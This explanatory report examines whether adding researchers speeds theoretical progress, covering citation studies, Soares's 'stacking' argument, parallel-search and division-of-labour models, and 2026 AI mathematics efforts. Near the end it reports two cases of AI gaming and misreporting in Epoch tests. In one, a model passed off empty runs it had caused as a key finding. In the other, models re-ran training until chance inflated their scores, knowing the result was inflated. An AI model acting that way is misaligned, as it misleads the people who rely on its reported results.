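In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 1960–2014. Their database sorts papers into 241 subjects, and they measured a subject's size by the number of papers published in it each year. They checked how much the ranking of each subject's fifty most-cited papers changed from one year to the next. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.25 in subjects with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in those with 100,000, where the top papers mostly stayed in the same order.

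The most-cited papers also received a larger share of citations as fields grew. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the share of the least-cited half had fallen from 43.7% to just over 20%.

Chu and Evans propose two causes. Overloaded readers judge a new paper by its relation to work they already know, which pushes authors to present their ideas as extensions of famous papers. New ideas also compete for attention, and if too many arrive at once, none gets enough to spread through the field. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) called this a plausible hypothesis, and Chu and Evans acknowledge that their data cannot rule out others.

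Age could also explain the stable ranking. A young field may try several approaches, settle on a good one and grow because of it, in which case the stability is a sign of success. Chu and Evans tested this in their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* by comparing each subject with itself at different sizes and accounting for the year. With these controls, ten times as many papers raised the correlation by only 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. At that rate, going from 1,000 papers to 100,000 would add 0.18, a little over a third of the difference between 0.25 and 0.74.

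Luck could explain some of the rest. If two papers in a small field average 10 and 12 citations a year, they will often swap ranks by chance, but two papers that average 1,000 and 1,200 almost never will. A field can also progress rapidly while its citation ranking stays stable. The same paper, which describes a method for measuring protein, has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans agree that the field has hardly been stagnant.

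Using scores from Wu and colleagues' data, they also found that disruptive papers make up a smaller share of the total in large subjects. These scores are open to the same objections about longer reference lists as the 2019 study. If they are roughly right, though, the share of highly disruptive papers and the number of them move in opposite directions:

| Papers a year | Share in the most disruptive 5% of all papers | Number of such papers |
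|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

A hundred times as many papers would thus include about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, even though their share of all papers would fall.

Later studies give the overload argument mixed support. The subjects Chu and Evans used may have been too broad, since people mostly read within a specialty. *Disruptive papers in science are losing impact* (2023) used narrower fields within physics and found the same concentration of citations in the larger ones, where disruptive papers also received less attention. But *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) found that as disciplines grew, the share of papers left uncited after two years fell in every one. Longer reference lists could produce that result even if people read no more carefully.

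Kedrick and colleagues found that the share of papers opening a gap in their map of concepts ranges from 0.47% in medicine to 5.78% in art. They attribute much of this variation to how many papers each field publishes. They add that the physical and biological sciences, which have more unified frameworks, tend to fill gaps quickly, so few are visible at any time. A low share can therefore also mean that a field follows up new directions quickly.

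### How many papers newcomers bring

Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, followed six fields from their beginnings. In each one, the number of new papers in a year was related to the number of new authors by

$$\Delta\text{Publications} = C\,(\Delta\text{Authors})^{\alpha},$$

where $C$ is a constant. If $\alpha$ is 1, twice as many new authors come with twice as many papers. Above 1, the number of papers per new author rises as recruitment grows, and below 1 it falls.

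| Field | $\alpha$ | Papers if new authors double |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing, from the mid-1990s | 1.37 | × 2.6 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.32 | × 2.5 |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.28 | × 2.4 |
| Cosmic strings | 1.13 | × 2.2 |
| Quantum computing, earlier | 1.00 | × 2.0 |
| H5N1 influenza | 0.87 | × 1.8 |
| Prions and scrapie | 0.78 | × 1.7 |

Bettencourt and colleagues interpret a value above 1 as a sign of opening opportunities and a value below 1 as typical of a dying subject. That seems too strong, because H5N1 influenza was a young, fast-growing field, and its low value could simply mean that its teams were getting larger.

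The two purely theoretical fields, inflation and cosmic strings, show another problem with counting papers. They were rival explanations of the universe's large-scale structure, and later measurements favoured inflation. Yet $\alpha$ was above 1 for cosmic strings too, so researchers can become more productive on this measure while working on a theory that later evidence counts against.

Quantum computing is the most useful case for agency research because its exponent changed. For over twenty years, people were interested but had few concrete results, and $\alpha$ was 1. In the mid-1990s, Peter Shor and Lov Grover found algorithms that would let a quantum computer beat an ordinary one at particular tasks, and physicists built the first small demonstrations. Recruitment then rose sharply, and $\alpha$ increased to 1.37. This fits Kuhn's view that extra people are more useful once a field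 has an agreed way to make progress, although Bettencourt and colleagues think funding and media attention may have contributed.

They also modelled recruitment as an epidemic, in which researchers catch an idea from others and publish on it after an incubation period. The fitted period was five years for inflation and four for cosmic strings. If a theoretical field doubled its intake, the newcomers might therefore take about four or five years to publish.

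### What happens when a leading scientist dies

A field can change direction while its size stays about the same. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still doing research, at a median age of 61. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. The subfields that lost a scientist averaged 76 articles each by the year of the death.

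After the death, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, and everyone else published 8.6% more. The co-authors had written about 11% of the papers. So if a subfield would otherwise have produced 100 papers, the co-authors would write about 9 instead of 11, and other people about 97 instead of 89. The total would rise by about 5%, which could be due to chance.

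The growth came mostly from people who had worked on other subjects, and hardly any came from the star's direct competitors. The newcomers' papers addressed the subfield's main questions using newer ideas and often did not cite the star. Among papers by people who had never worked with the star, the number in the top 1% by citations rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

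The stars had probably not excluded outsiders on purpose, since only six of the 452 had recently edited a journal or sat on a panel awarding federal grants. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders did not want to challenge a famous scientist. Fewer outsiders seemed to enter subfields whose members often wrote papers together or shared a narrow set of ideas, but these differences were not statistically significant.

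The newcomers did not publish more papers overall, so they published less in the subfields they left. Science as a whole gained only if the newcomers moved to better problems.

### Progress as a power of the number of researchers

Economists commonly describe how research adds to the stock of ideas, $A$, with the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,L^{\lambda} A^{\varphi}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\varphi$ is positive if existing ideas make new ones easier to find and negative if the easy ones are running out. The exponent $\lambda$ measures the effect of more people working at the same time, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes.

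For a given stock of ideas, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by $2^{\lambda}$, which is 1.68 if $\lambda$ is 0.75 and 1.32 if $\lambda$ is 0.4. Doubling the rate of progress would take 2.5 times as many researchers in the first case and 5.7 times as many in the second. A field that grew from forty people to four hundred would progress 5.6 times as fast if $\lambda$ is 0.75 and 2.5 times as fast if it is 0.4.

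Estimates of $\lambda$ vary so widely that the size of the effect is hard to judge. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined earlier studies for this reason, and the combined estimates suggest fairly strong diminishing returns. The equation may also leave out an important factor, research equipment. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, found that equipment and researchers are hard to substitute for each other, so hiring people without equipping them would achieve less than the equation predicts.

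Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known evidence of diminishing returns in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided the growth rate of a useful quantity by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but this came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the working paper, Bloom and colleagues (2017) calculated that American research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in the economy's productivity had slowed by a factor of less than two. Growth per researcher had therefore fallen by a factor of 41.

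These figures combine the growing difficulty of the problems with crowding among researchers. If researchers never got in each other's way, so that $\lambda$ was 1, doubling the number of transistors would have become 18 times harder. If $\lambda$ was 0.4, 18 times as many researchers would do only $18^{0.4}$, or about 3.2, times as much useful work. The task would then be 3.2 times harder, and crowding would account for the rest. A funder needs to know how much each effect contributes, because a smaller field would avoid the crowding but its problems would be just as hard.

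Bloom and colleagues also measure ideas as percentage improvements, so a constant number of researchers counts as equally productive over time only if it sustains exponential growth. This measure makes sense for chips and crop yields, but nobody can say by what percentage Shannon's theorem improved on Hartley's formula.

### What carries over to a field of tens or hundreds

Overload is a weak argument against enlarging a very small field. In a field that publishes 100,000 papers a year, a researcher would have to look at about 2,000 a week to keep up. Forty researchers who each write two papers a year produce only 80, and everyone can read them all. Four hundred researchers would produce 800, or about 15 a week, and people would probably begin to skip some. They might then need good reviews or a selective journal.

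The subfields Azoulay and colleagues studied had about as many papers as a small theoretical field might have, but they belonged to an enormous discipline. American medical schools alone employ more than 200,000 faculty members, many of whom could move into a neighbouring subfield without retraining. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to other sciences. They also suggest that gatekeeping may help a field at its beginning by letting people build on shared assumptions. In agency research, where people still disagree about the definitions, gatekeeping could just as easily protect the wrong assumptions.

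Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, studied how large a field was when its separate groups of co-authors joined into one network, with nearly everyone connected by a chain of joint papers. The fields were still small at that point, with 114 authors in cosmological inflation, 171 in quantum computing, 228 in cosmic strings and 915 in string theory. They take this merging as a sign that researchers have come to share questions, concepts and methods.

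These numbers don't establish a minimum size for a theoretical field, because they range from 18 to 6,285 across the nine fields in the study, and co-authorship counts leave out people who share a theory but write alone. The network may also result from agreement rather than cause it. If so, paying researchers from rival schools to write papers together would connect the network without settling their disagreements.

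The value of $\lambda$ is the hardest to carry over, because it depends on how difficult the problem is for the people already working on it. If independent attempts would on average produce only 0.1 discoveries of a theory, doubling the number of attempts nearly doubles the chance of success, so $\lambda$ is 0.93. If the average is three, doubling mostly produces duplicate discoveries, and $\lambda$ is 0.07. An estimate from the whole American economy averages over both kinds of problem. Defining an agent may be one of the hard problems, in which case $\lambda$ could be close to 1, provided the newcomers are as able as the present researchers and actually work on it.

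## How extra researchers change the time to a result: models with numbers

If a field grows from forty researchers to four hundred, more work gets done each year, but the theory may not arrive any sooner, because some steps can't begin until earlier ones are finished. The exponent λ in the production equation measures crowding among people working at the same time, not this waiting.

### The argument that researchers do not stack

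Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2023 that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many highly skilled people would not finish the job in about a quarter of the time. He saw each newcomer who could lead research start a new direction. In his view, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two early leaders of the subject, gain nothing from each other's programmes, and later arrivals such as John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy did not really speed up either of them.

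Soares had tried several ways to get people who could each lead research to lead it in the same direction, and none worked. He thinks this is because there are a great many possible approaches, few people have an intuition that can guide them along one, and two such people seldom have the same intuition. He grants that someone else might succeed, and that a like-minded partner and good support might double a leader's speed.

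Soares thinks this is a healthy way for a field to develop, but a reason to worry if time is short. In his toy model, every direction would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of study, so the theory arrives 30 years after the first researcher starts, however many others join. He admits the model is crude, and expects that in reality extra people would save some time, though not necessarily much.

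The history of older fields partly supports Soares. Shannon's colleagues could not follow his theory, and the founders of causal inference worked out separate approaches. But Glymour and his students shared one direction for years, and Nash, Shapley and Shubik all extended the same book. People who replied to Soares added that researchers help each other indirectly, because newcomers can read about earlier attempts and avoid their dead ends. One commenter partly blamed culture, saying that alignment researchers enjoy reinventing ideas, whereas academic journals make authors build on earlier work. If that is right, different incentives would lead researchers to build on each other's work more.

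In another of Soares's models, people can share most of the work. Solving the problem takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in separate five-year pieces, and the other 100 come in four pieces that each take one person 25 years. Ten people would need 100 years, twenty would need 50, and forty would need 25. Four hundred would also need 25, because no one can finish a long piece faster. With these invented numbers, it makes sense to enlarge a field of ten but not a field of forty.

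### A race between directions

Several replies objected that directions do not all take equally long. If many people set out separately, one of them may get there early. Let $F(t)$ be the chance that a single direction has succeeded by time $t$. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent directions has succeeded by then is

$$1 - (1 - F(t))^n.$$

The simplest case is an exponential distribution, in which a direction has the same chance of succeeding each year, however long people have already worked on it. If the average time to success is 30 years, that chance is about 3% a year. With ten researchers on ten different directions, a success is ten times as likely at any moment, so the first one comes after 3 years on average. With $n$ directions, the average is $30/n$ years. The average would also be 3 years if all ten researchers worked on one direction and together progressed ten times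 as fast as one.

In a more plausible model, some of the time is unavoidable. Suppose every direction needs 10 years, followed by an exponentially distributed wait that averages 20 more. With $n$ independent directions, the first success then comes after $10 + 20/n$ years on average.

| Independent directions | Always 30 years | Exponential, average 30 | 10 years, then exponential, average 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
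| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| 4 | 30 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 12 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 10.2 |

The exponential model is hard to believe for large numbers of people, since it predicts a result in 0.3 years, which is less than four months. In the last column, ten directions save 18 years, and another ninety save less than two more.

Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, tested these formulas on computers. They ran a partly random search program on three mathematical puzzles, at least about 650 times each. Then they ran copies on up to 256 processors at once and stopped when the first copy found a solution. For a puzzle about placing marks on a grid, 256 processors needed about 290 times fewer steps than one, which is close to the exponential prediction. For a large magic square and a puzzle about ordering musical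 notes, they needed only 45 and 48 times fewer steps, respectively.

The difference depends largely on how the shortest possible run compares with the average one. In the notes puzzle, the shortest run took 1.1% of the average number of steps, so no number of added processors could speed up the search by more than a factor of about 91. In agency research, 1% of a 30-year average would be less than four months, and the real minimum is surely longer.

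### When most directions fail

The models so far assume that every direction eventually succeeds. Another reply to Soares was that most directions probably lead nowhere, but nobody can tell which until someone has tried them. If each direction has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent directions works is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 40% for ten directions and 92% for fifty. Extra people can therefore be very valuable even if Soares is right that they save no time. Fifty researchers working separately on different directions might all need 30 years, but at least one would probably have a theory at the end.

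An answer in the forum discussion *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* proposes this strategy with a hundred or a thousand small teams, of which perhaps 1% succeed. A hundred independent teams with a 1% chance each would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

The gain is much smaller if the directions share an assumption that may be false. Altair's approach to agent structure, for example, relies on a clean boundary between the agent and its environment. Suppose every direction relied on this assumption, and it had a 50% chance of being a workable starting point. Each direction's overall chance stays at 5% if its chance is 10% when the assumption holds and zero when it doesn't. The table also includes a case where the assumption has a 20% chance of holding, and each direction's chance is 25% if it does.

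| Directions | Independent | Shared assumption, 50% likely | Shared assumption, 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 19% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 20% |

If fifty directions all rely on an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and each has a 5% chance of success overall, adding another of the same kind would raise the chance that at least one succeeds by less than 0.03 percentage points. Adding a direction that also has a 5% chance but doesn't rely on the assumption would raise it by 2.5 points, nearly a hundred times as much.

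Lo (2021), in *Can Financial Economics Cure Cancer?*, did a similar calculation for an investor who pays for 150 cancer drug projects, each with a 5% chance of success. If the projects are independent, the chance of at least three successes is 98.2%. If the correlation between any two projects is 10%, the chance falls to 89.3%. It is 56.1% at a correlation of 40% and 22.9% at 80%. Lo repeats a drug executive's comparison of the industry with a children's football team, where everybody crowds around the ball. Companies have good scientific reasons to do this, since one successful treatment makes similar ones more promising. Newcomers to a theory who learn it from the same few people may crowd together for equally good reasons.

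### The cost of talking to everyone

Researchers who work together also have to talk. A group of $n$ people contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 5 people have 10 pairs and 50 people have 1,225. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends one of those hours talking with each colleague. Each person then has $41 - n$ hours left, and the group has $n(41-n)$ hours for research. Five people have 180 hours and twenty have 420, which is the most any group can have. Forty people have 40 hours in total, the same as one person working alone.

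Fifty people can instead form ten teams of five, with one member of each team also meeting the other nine teams' representatives. Only 145 pairs then need to keep in touch, which leaves 1,710 hours a week for research. The time spent on communication is therefore an argument against large teams much more than against a large field.

More pairs also mean more chances of a good partnership. In the same forum discussion, Nathan Helm-Burger guesses from experience in academia that between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 pairs of competent researchers on a new problem would make each other more productive. At those rates, if pairs are independent, a group of ten has a 4% to 20% chance of containing at least one such pair, which would explain why Soares's attempts failed. A group of fifty has at least a 70% chance, though finding the pair would take many introductions. These estimates rest on one person's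 guess, but they are a reason to expect more stacking in a larger field.

Some research groups deliberately limit how much they talk to each other. Gautheron's *Social dilemmas in science* describes ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Each has about 3,000 collaborators and their goals are nearly identical, but they develop separate instruments and at times restrict communication between their teams. This duplicates a lot of expensive work, but it makes it more likely that at least one design succeeds and lets each team check the other's discoveries.

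### Dividing people between two methods

*The Division of Cognitive Labor*, by the philosopher Kitcher (1990), asks how a scientific community should divide its researchers among rival methods. In an imagined example, chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule can either study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. They all agree that the photographs are more promising, so they all use them, and they still haven't found the structure.

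In one version, $n$ people using method $i$ have a chance of success

$$p_i(n) = P_i\,(1 - e^{-kn}),$$

where $P_i$ is the method's chance with unlimited people and $k$ measures how quickly it responds to extra ones. Only one of the methods can work. Let $P_1$ be 60%, $P_2$ be 30% and $k$ be 0.1. If forty chemists all use the first method, their chance of success is 59%. If 23 use the first and 17 the second, it is 78.5%. With seven people or fewer, though, all of them should use the first. On this model, newcomers who start new directions are doing what a larger field needs.

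Kitcher noticed that ambitious researchers can divide themselves well between methods without a planner. Suppose a prize goes to one of the people who used the successful method, each with an equal chance. People will then leave a crowded method for a less promising one with fewer competitors. In this example they settle with 30 on the more promising method and 10 on the other, which gives a 76% chance of success.

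In Kitcher's other version, a method needs a critical mass of researchers. Suppose each of two methods reaches its full chance of success with twenty people and is nearly useless with one or two. Forty chemists could reach a 90% chance of success by splitting evenly. But if all forty start on the first method, each has a 1.5% chance of the prize, and someone who switched to the second method alone would have a 0.2% chance. Nobody would gain by switching unless at least eleven people moved together. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can help, because their students move with them. The founding teams in the four older fields had one to four members, so those theories, at least, did not need a critical mass of twenty.

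Kitcher assumed that scientists can judge each method's prospects and that everyone can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. The second assumption is doubtful in agency research, where people disagree about what a definition of an agent should achieve. The model's results are also sensitive to its assumptions. Michael Weisberg reports on a web page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that he and Ryan Muldoon weakened two of them slightly and got qualitatively different behaviour. In their own model, published in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), scientists explore a landscape of approaches without knowing beforehand which are good. They found that mavericks, who avoid what others have tried, make followers more productive. Soares's independent leaders might likewise speed up the people who come after them, even if they don't speed up each other.

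### Whether researchers should hear less from each other

A research community can lose its diversity when unlucky results spread among its members. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) simulates scientists who choose between two options. For example, they could be doctors choosing between an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. The doctors know the old treatment's success rate but not whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment seems better, then hears the results of some colleagues.

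In Zollman's model, the new treatment is so slightly better than the old one that a doctor who uses it will see fewer than 500 successes about 46% of the time. If all the doctors hear about every result, a few bad rounds can persuade everyone to drop the new treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If they form a ring and each hears from only two neighbours, some will probably keep trying it. Zollman found that the ring was more likely to reach the right answer but took longer.

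Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with different parameters, running each setting at least 10,000 times. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. With a hundred doctors and the original 50.1%, the ring always reached the right answer but took 1,977 rounds on average. Full communication reached it 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Less communication helped only when the group was small, data were scarce and the options were nearly equal.

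Zollman largely accepts this. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), he writes that the value of diversity depends critically on how difficult the problem is, and that preserving diversity slows agreement. He also reports experiments in which groups of people searching for good solutions sometimes did better with limited information.

Zollman's model may not fit agency research, even though the field seems to meet the conditions for his effect, since it is small, has little evidence and struggles to compare its theories. The scientists in the model choose between two known options and get countable results every round. People looking for a definition of an agent may need one that nobody has proposed yet, and they have no success rate to count. Even when the effect is real, Rosenstock and colleagues point out that there are better remedies than keeping researchers unaware of each other's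 results. Researchers can read everything and still be stubborn enough to continue with an unpopular theory.

### What someone would have to measure

The time saved by racing several directions depends on the shortest time in which one could succeed, relative to the average. Truchet and colleagues measured this by running the same search hundreds of times, but nobody can found the same field twice. The range of 4 to 18 years for founders in the older fields comes only from teams that succeeded. A register of new directions in agency research, including those that failed, would eventually give a better estimate. Intermediate results, such as the first theorem another group uses, would give an earlier one.

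The register should also list what each direction assumes. Ten directions that share a doubtful assumption are much less likely to produce a success than ten independent ones, even if their vocabularies differ. If researchers abandoned several directions for the same reason, that would be evidence that the field is less diverse than it looks.

Stacking is the easiest of these things to test directly. A funder with more good applicants than places could draw lots to decide which existing directions get a new member, then compare their progress with that of the others. The sample would be small, so only a large effect would show. To judge progress fairly, researchers from rival directions could write down in advance which results would impress them. If they could not name any, that would cast doubt on Kitcher's assumption that people recognise a correct answer.

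## What large groups and AI systems do with stated and unstated problems

When researchers agree in advance what would count as an answer, they can divide up the search and recognise a solution. Many problems in mathematics are like this, and in recent years large groups of people and AI agents have solved some of them. Agency researchers are mostly still looking for the right statement to prove, so it matters how much these successes depended on already having one.

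### Polymath and the Equational Theories Project

In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large number of people could do mathematics together. He chose the problem himself, finding a more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, and suggested a way to start. According to the theorem, if a noughts-and-crosses board has enough dimensions, filling any fixed percentage of its cells, even 1%, always completes a line. Mathematicians had known this since 1991, but only through a difficult proof that used methods from another branch of mathematics.

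Gowers asked people to post small, unfinished ideas instead of going away to work alone. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, ran a parallel discussion about small boards on his blog. Anyone could join, but only 27 people commented. In under six weeks, they wrote about 800 comments and outlined a proof. This was the first Polymath project.

Polymath needed human moderators to review and combine the contributions, as Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Equational Theories Project*. This was one limit on its growth. The Equational Theories Project had more than fifty contributors and over twenty million statements to verify, so they gave most of the checking to a computer.

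The project concerned operations, which are rules that combine two things into a third, as addition does. For example, one operation combines two throws in rock-paper-scissors and gives the winning throw, or the same throw if they tie. The order of the two throws doesn't matter, so the operation obeys the commutative law. But it breaks the associative law, because the grouping of three throws does matter. Take rock, paper and scissors. Combining rock and paper first gives paper, and combining that with scissors gives scissors. Combining paper and scissors first gives scissors, and combining rock with that gives rock. The commutative law therefore does not imply the associative law.

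Bolan and colleagues took the 4,694 simplest laws and asked, for each of the $4694 \times 4693 = 22{,}028{,}942$ ordered pairs, whether the first law implies the second. Most of these questions didn't need their own proof. If a table like the one for rock-paper-scissors obeys ten of the laws and breaks the other 4,684, then none of those ten implies any of the others, which settles 46,840 questions. And if law A implies B and B implies C, nobody needs to prove separately that A implies C. The contributors needed formal proofs of 10,657 implications and 586,925 non-implications, less than 3% of the total.

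The organisers posted tasks, and contributors claimed them one at a time. Software prevented two people from holding the same task. The contributor then submitted a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so people who had never met could rely on each other's results. The group started in September 2024 and had settled every pair by April 2025.

The organisers chose the question, which came from a post on a mathematics website, partly because it suited crowds and computers. The project's success is therefore little evidence of how many good questions can be divided this way. Even on this question, about two dozen non-implications needed their own delicate constructions, and the hardest took several months. When the contributors repeated the exercise for finite sets only, they could not settle one implication and its mirror image. They also found some interesting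 new algebraic structures, so work on a fixed list of questions can turn up new concepts.

### Ten thousand agents and one statement

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description, which lists four statements, A to D. Proving any one of them is enough. A and B rule out this "blowup", while C and D say it can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

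OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents proved statement C. On September 1, 2026, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of Clay's problems, OpenAI's researchers set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, and proved that solutions can blow up with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They assigned the four statements to different groups of agents, encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. Another model took 17 hours to write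 it in Lean.

Ten thousand agents can produce a huge number of wrong arguments, so it helps to give them a statement whose proof can be checked. The formulas for running many attempts in parallel assume that somebody notices the first success. Lean makes this easy because it accepts a correct proof from any agent and rejects a flawed one, however persuasive. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people must still confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended. For Navier–Stokes, they could compare it with Fefferman's description. If someone proved a theorem in Lean about a new definition of "agent", Lean would confirm that the theorem follows from the definition, but it couldn't check whether the definition was good.

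The groups used each other's results rather than only racing each other. To that extent, the agents stacked, in Soares's sense, better than the human researchers he described. It is hard to say how much their number helped, because OpenAI switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through and does not report how smaller groups did on the same problem. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, told Quanta Magazine that the computation cost several million dollars.

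### Who supplied the ideas

Most mathematicians who worked on these equations after 2013 used computer simulations to find a likely blowup and then proved that the errors were too small to matter. Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his doctoral adviser in Madrid, Diego Córdoba, did not use computers. They combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow, into one that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations with an outside force, but the force was still too rough to meet Clay's conditions, which require it to be smooth.

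Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic did this for the Euler equations in August 2026, with a lot of help from AI models. The rumour that started OpenAI's effort was about them. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* describes the dispute that followed. Buckmaster was suspicious because hardly anyone else was using smooth forces, and he had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He says he asked whether the company had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer. But he also says he doesn't know whether it used his data and is not accusing anyone.

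OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It points out that it prompted agents with all four statements, that the proofs differ, and that its Euler result needs no outside force while theirs does. It acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge solved the forced Euler problem first. In its announcement, it said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but called this unlikely. Bubeck called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory".

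Outsiders can't settle this without OpenAI's training records. But even if OpenAI is right about everything, people supplied important ideas. Fefferman and the Clay Institute supplied the problem statement. According to Quanta Magazine, both AI efforts relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy. The rumour suggested that the problem might be within reach, and OpenAI's researchers decided when to move agents onto it. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper describes the proof as the output of mathematicians and AI models working together.

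The agents also contributed a lot. They got past the obstacle that had stopped Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which surely took new ideas. Still, the direction came from two people whose methods made them outliers in their field, and a very large group finished the work within days once it tried. Information theory developed in a similar order, but much more slowly. Shannon's theorem came first, and many people then worked on codes for decades.

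Tao warned on Mastodon that even a rumour can now set off a massive AI effort to solve a problem before the people who started on it have finished, and that researchers may stop sharing promising directions as a result. A field that depends on a few people's unfinished ideas would lose a lot if they stopped sharing them.

### When nobody has stated the problem

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on the work its own staff do and grades them as it would employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the October 2026 round, in which the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that involve judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit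 on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty runs as a key finding about the models it was testing.

The November round included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the important results. But Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, so if the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 percentage points in a few weeks.

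Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes another Epoch test, which suggests that a clear target is not always enough. The test gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from earlier in 2026, 3,000 hours each on specialised chips to invent a better method for training language models. The comparison was a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. The models had a precise score to improve, but the better of the two achieved only 15% of the paper's gain after adjusting for speed, and it seems to have copied older methods. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a higher score, and their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the result.

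A target is much more useful for a large search if the searchers cannot reach it by accident or by cheating. If 10,000 agents repeated noisy experiments, the highest score would partly reflect luck, whereas luck cannot make Lean accept a false proof. The 2026 study *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* tested agents on whole research projects and found a similar weakness in grading. It concludes that an AI reviewer of the resulting papers cannot be trusted on its own, and that computing power is not the bottleneck.

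AI systems have also had successes. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and that when the business professor Ethan Mollick asked it for original academic research, the result was interesting and useful. The physics problems had already been stated, while Mollick left the model much more freedom.

None of these tests asked a model to define a vague concept, but a tester could adapt Epoch's method to do so. The tester could take a definition that a field has recently adopted, find a model whose training data ends before the definition appeared, and ask it to define the same concept. Grading would be difficult because a good answer need not resemble the human one, just as Turing's definition of computation did not resemble Church's. Instead of comparing the two definitions, the tester could check whether the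 model's definition supports a theorem that researchers in the field find surprising or useful.

### Solutions without understanding

Theoretical computer science has plenty of stated problems, and its researchers are seeing what happens when solutions take little effort to produce. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. It lists 1,665 for 2027. The committee has 99 members, so if three of them read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read.

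STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the committee's reasons for changing its rules before the deadline. AI tools have made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. An author who solves one this way may be unable to say why it matters or what to try next. The committee also expected many more mediocre papers, including some from people who don't know the field's standards.

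The new rules include these:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry the names of their authors, who must all be human.
- An author must appear in a video of 20 to 30 minutes that explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI, but they should disclose it.

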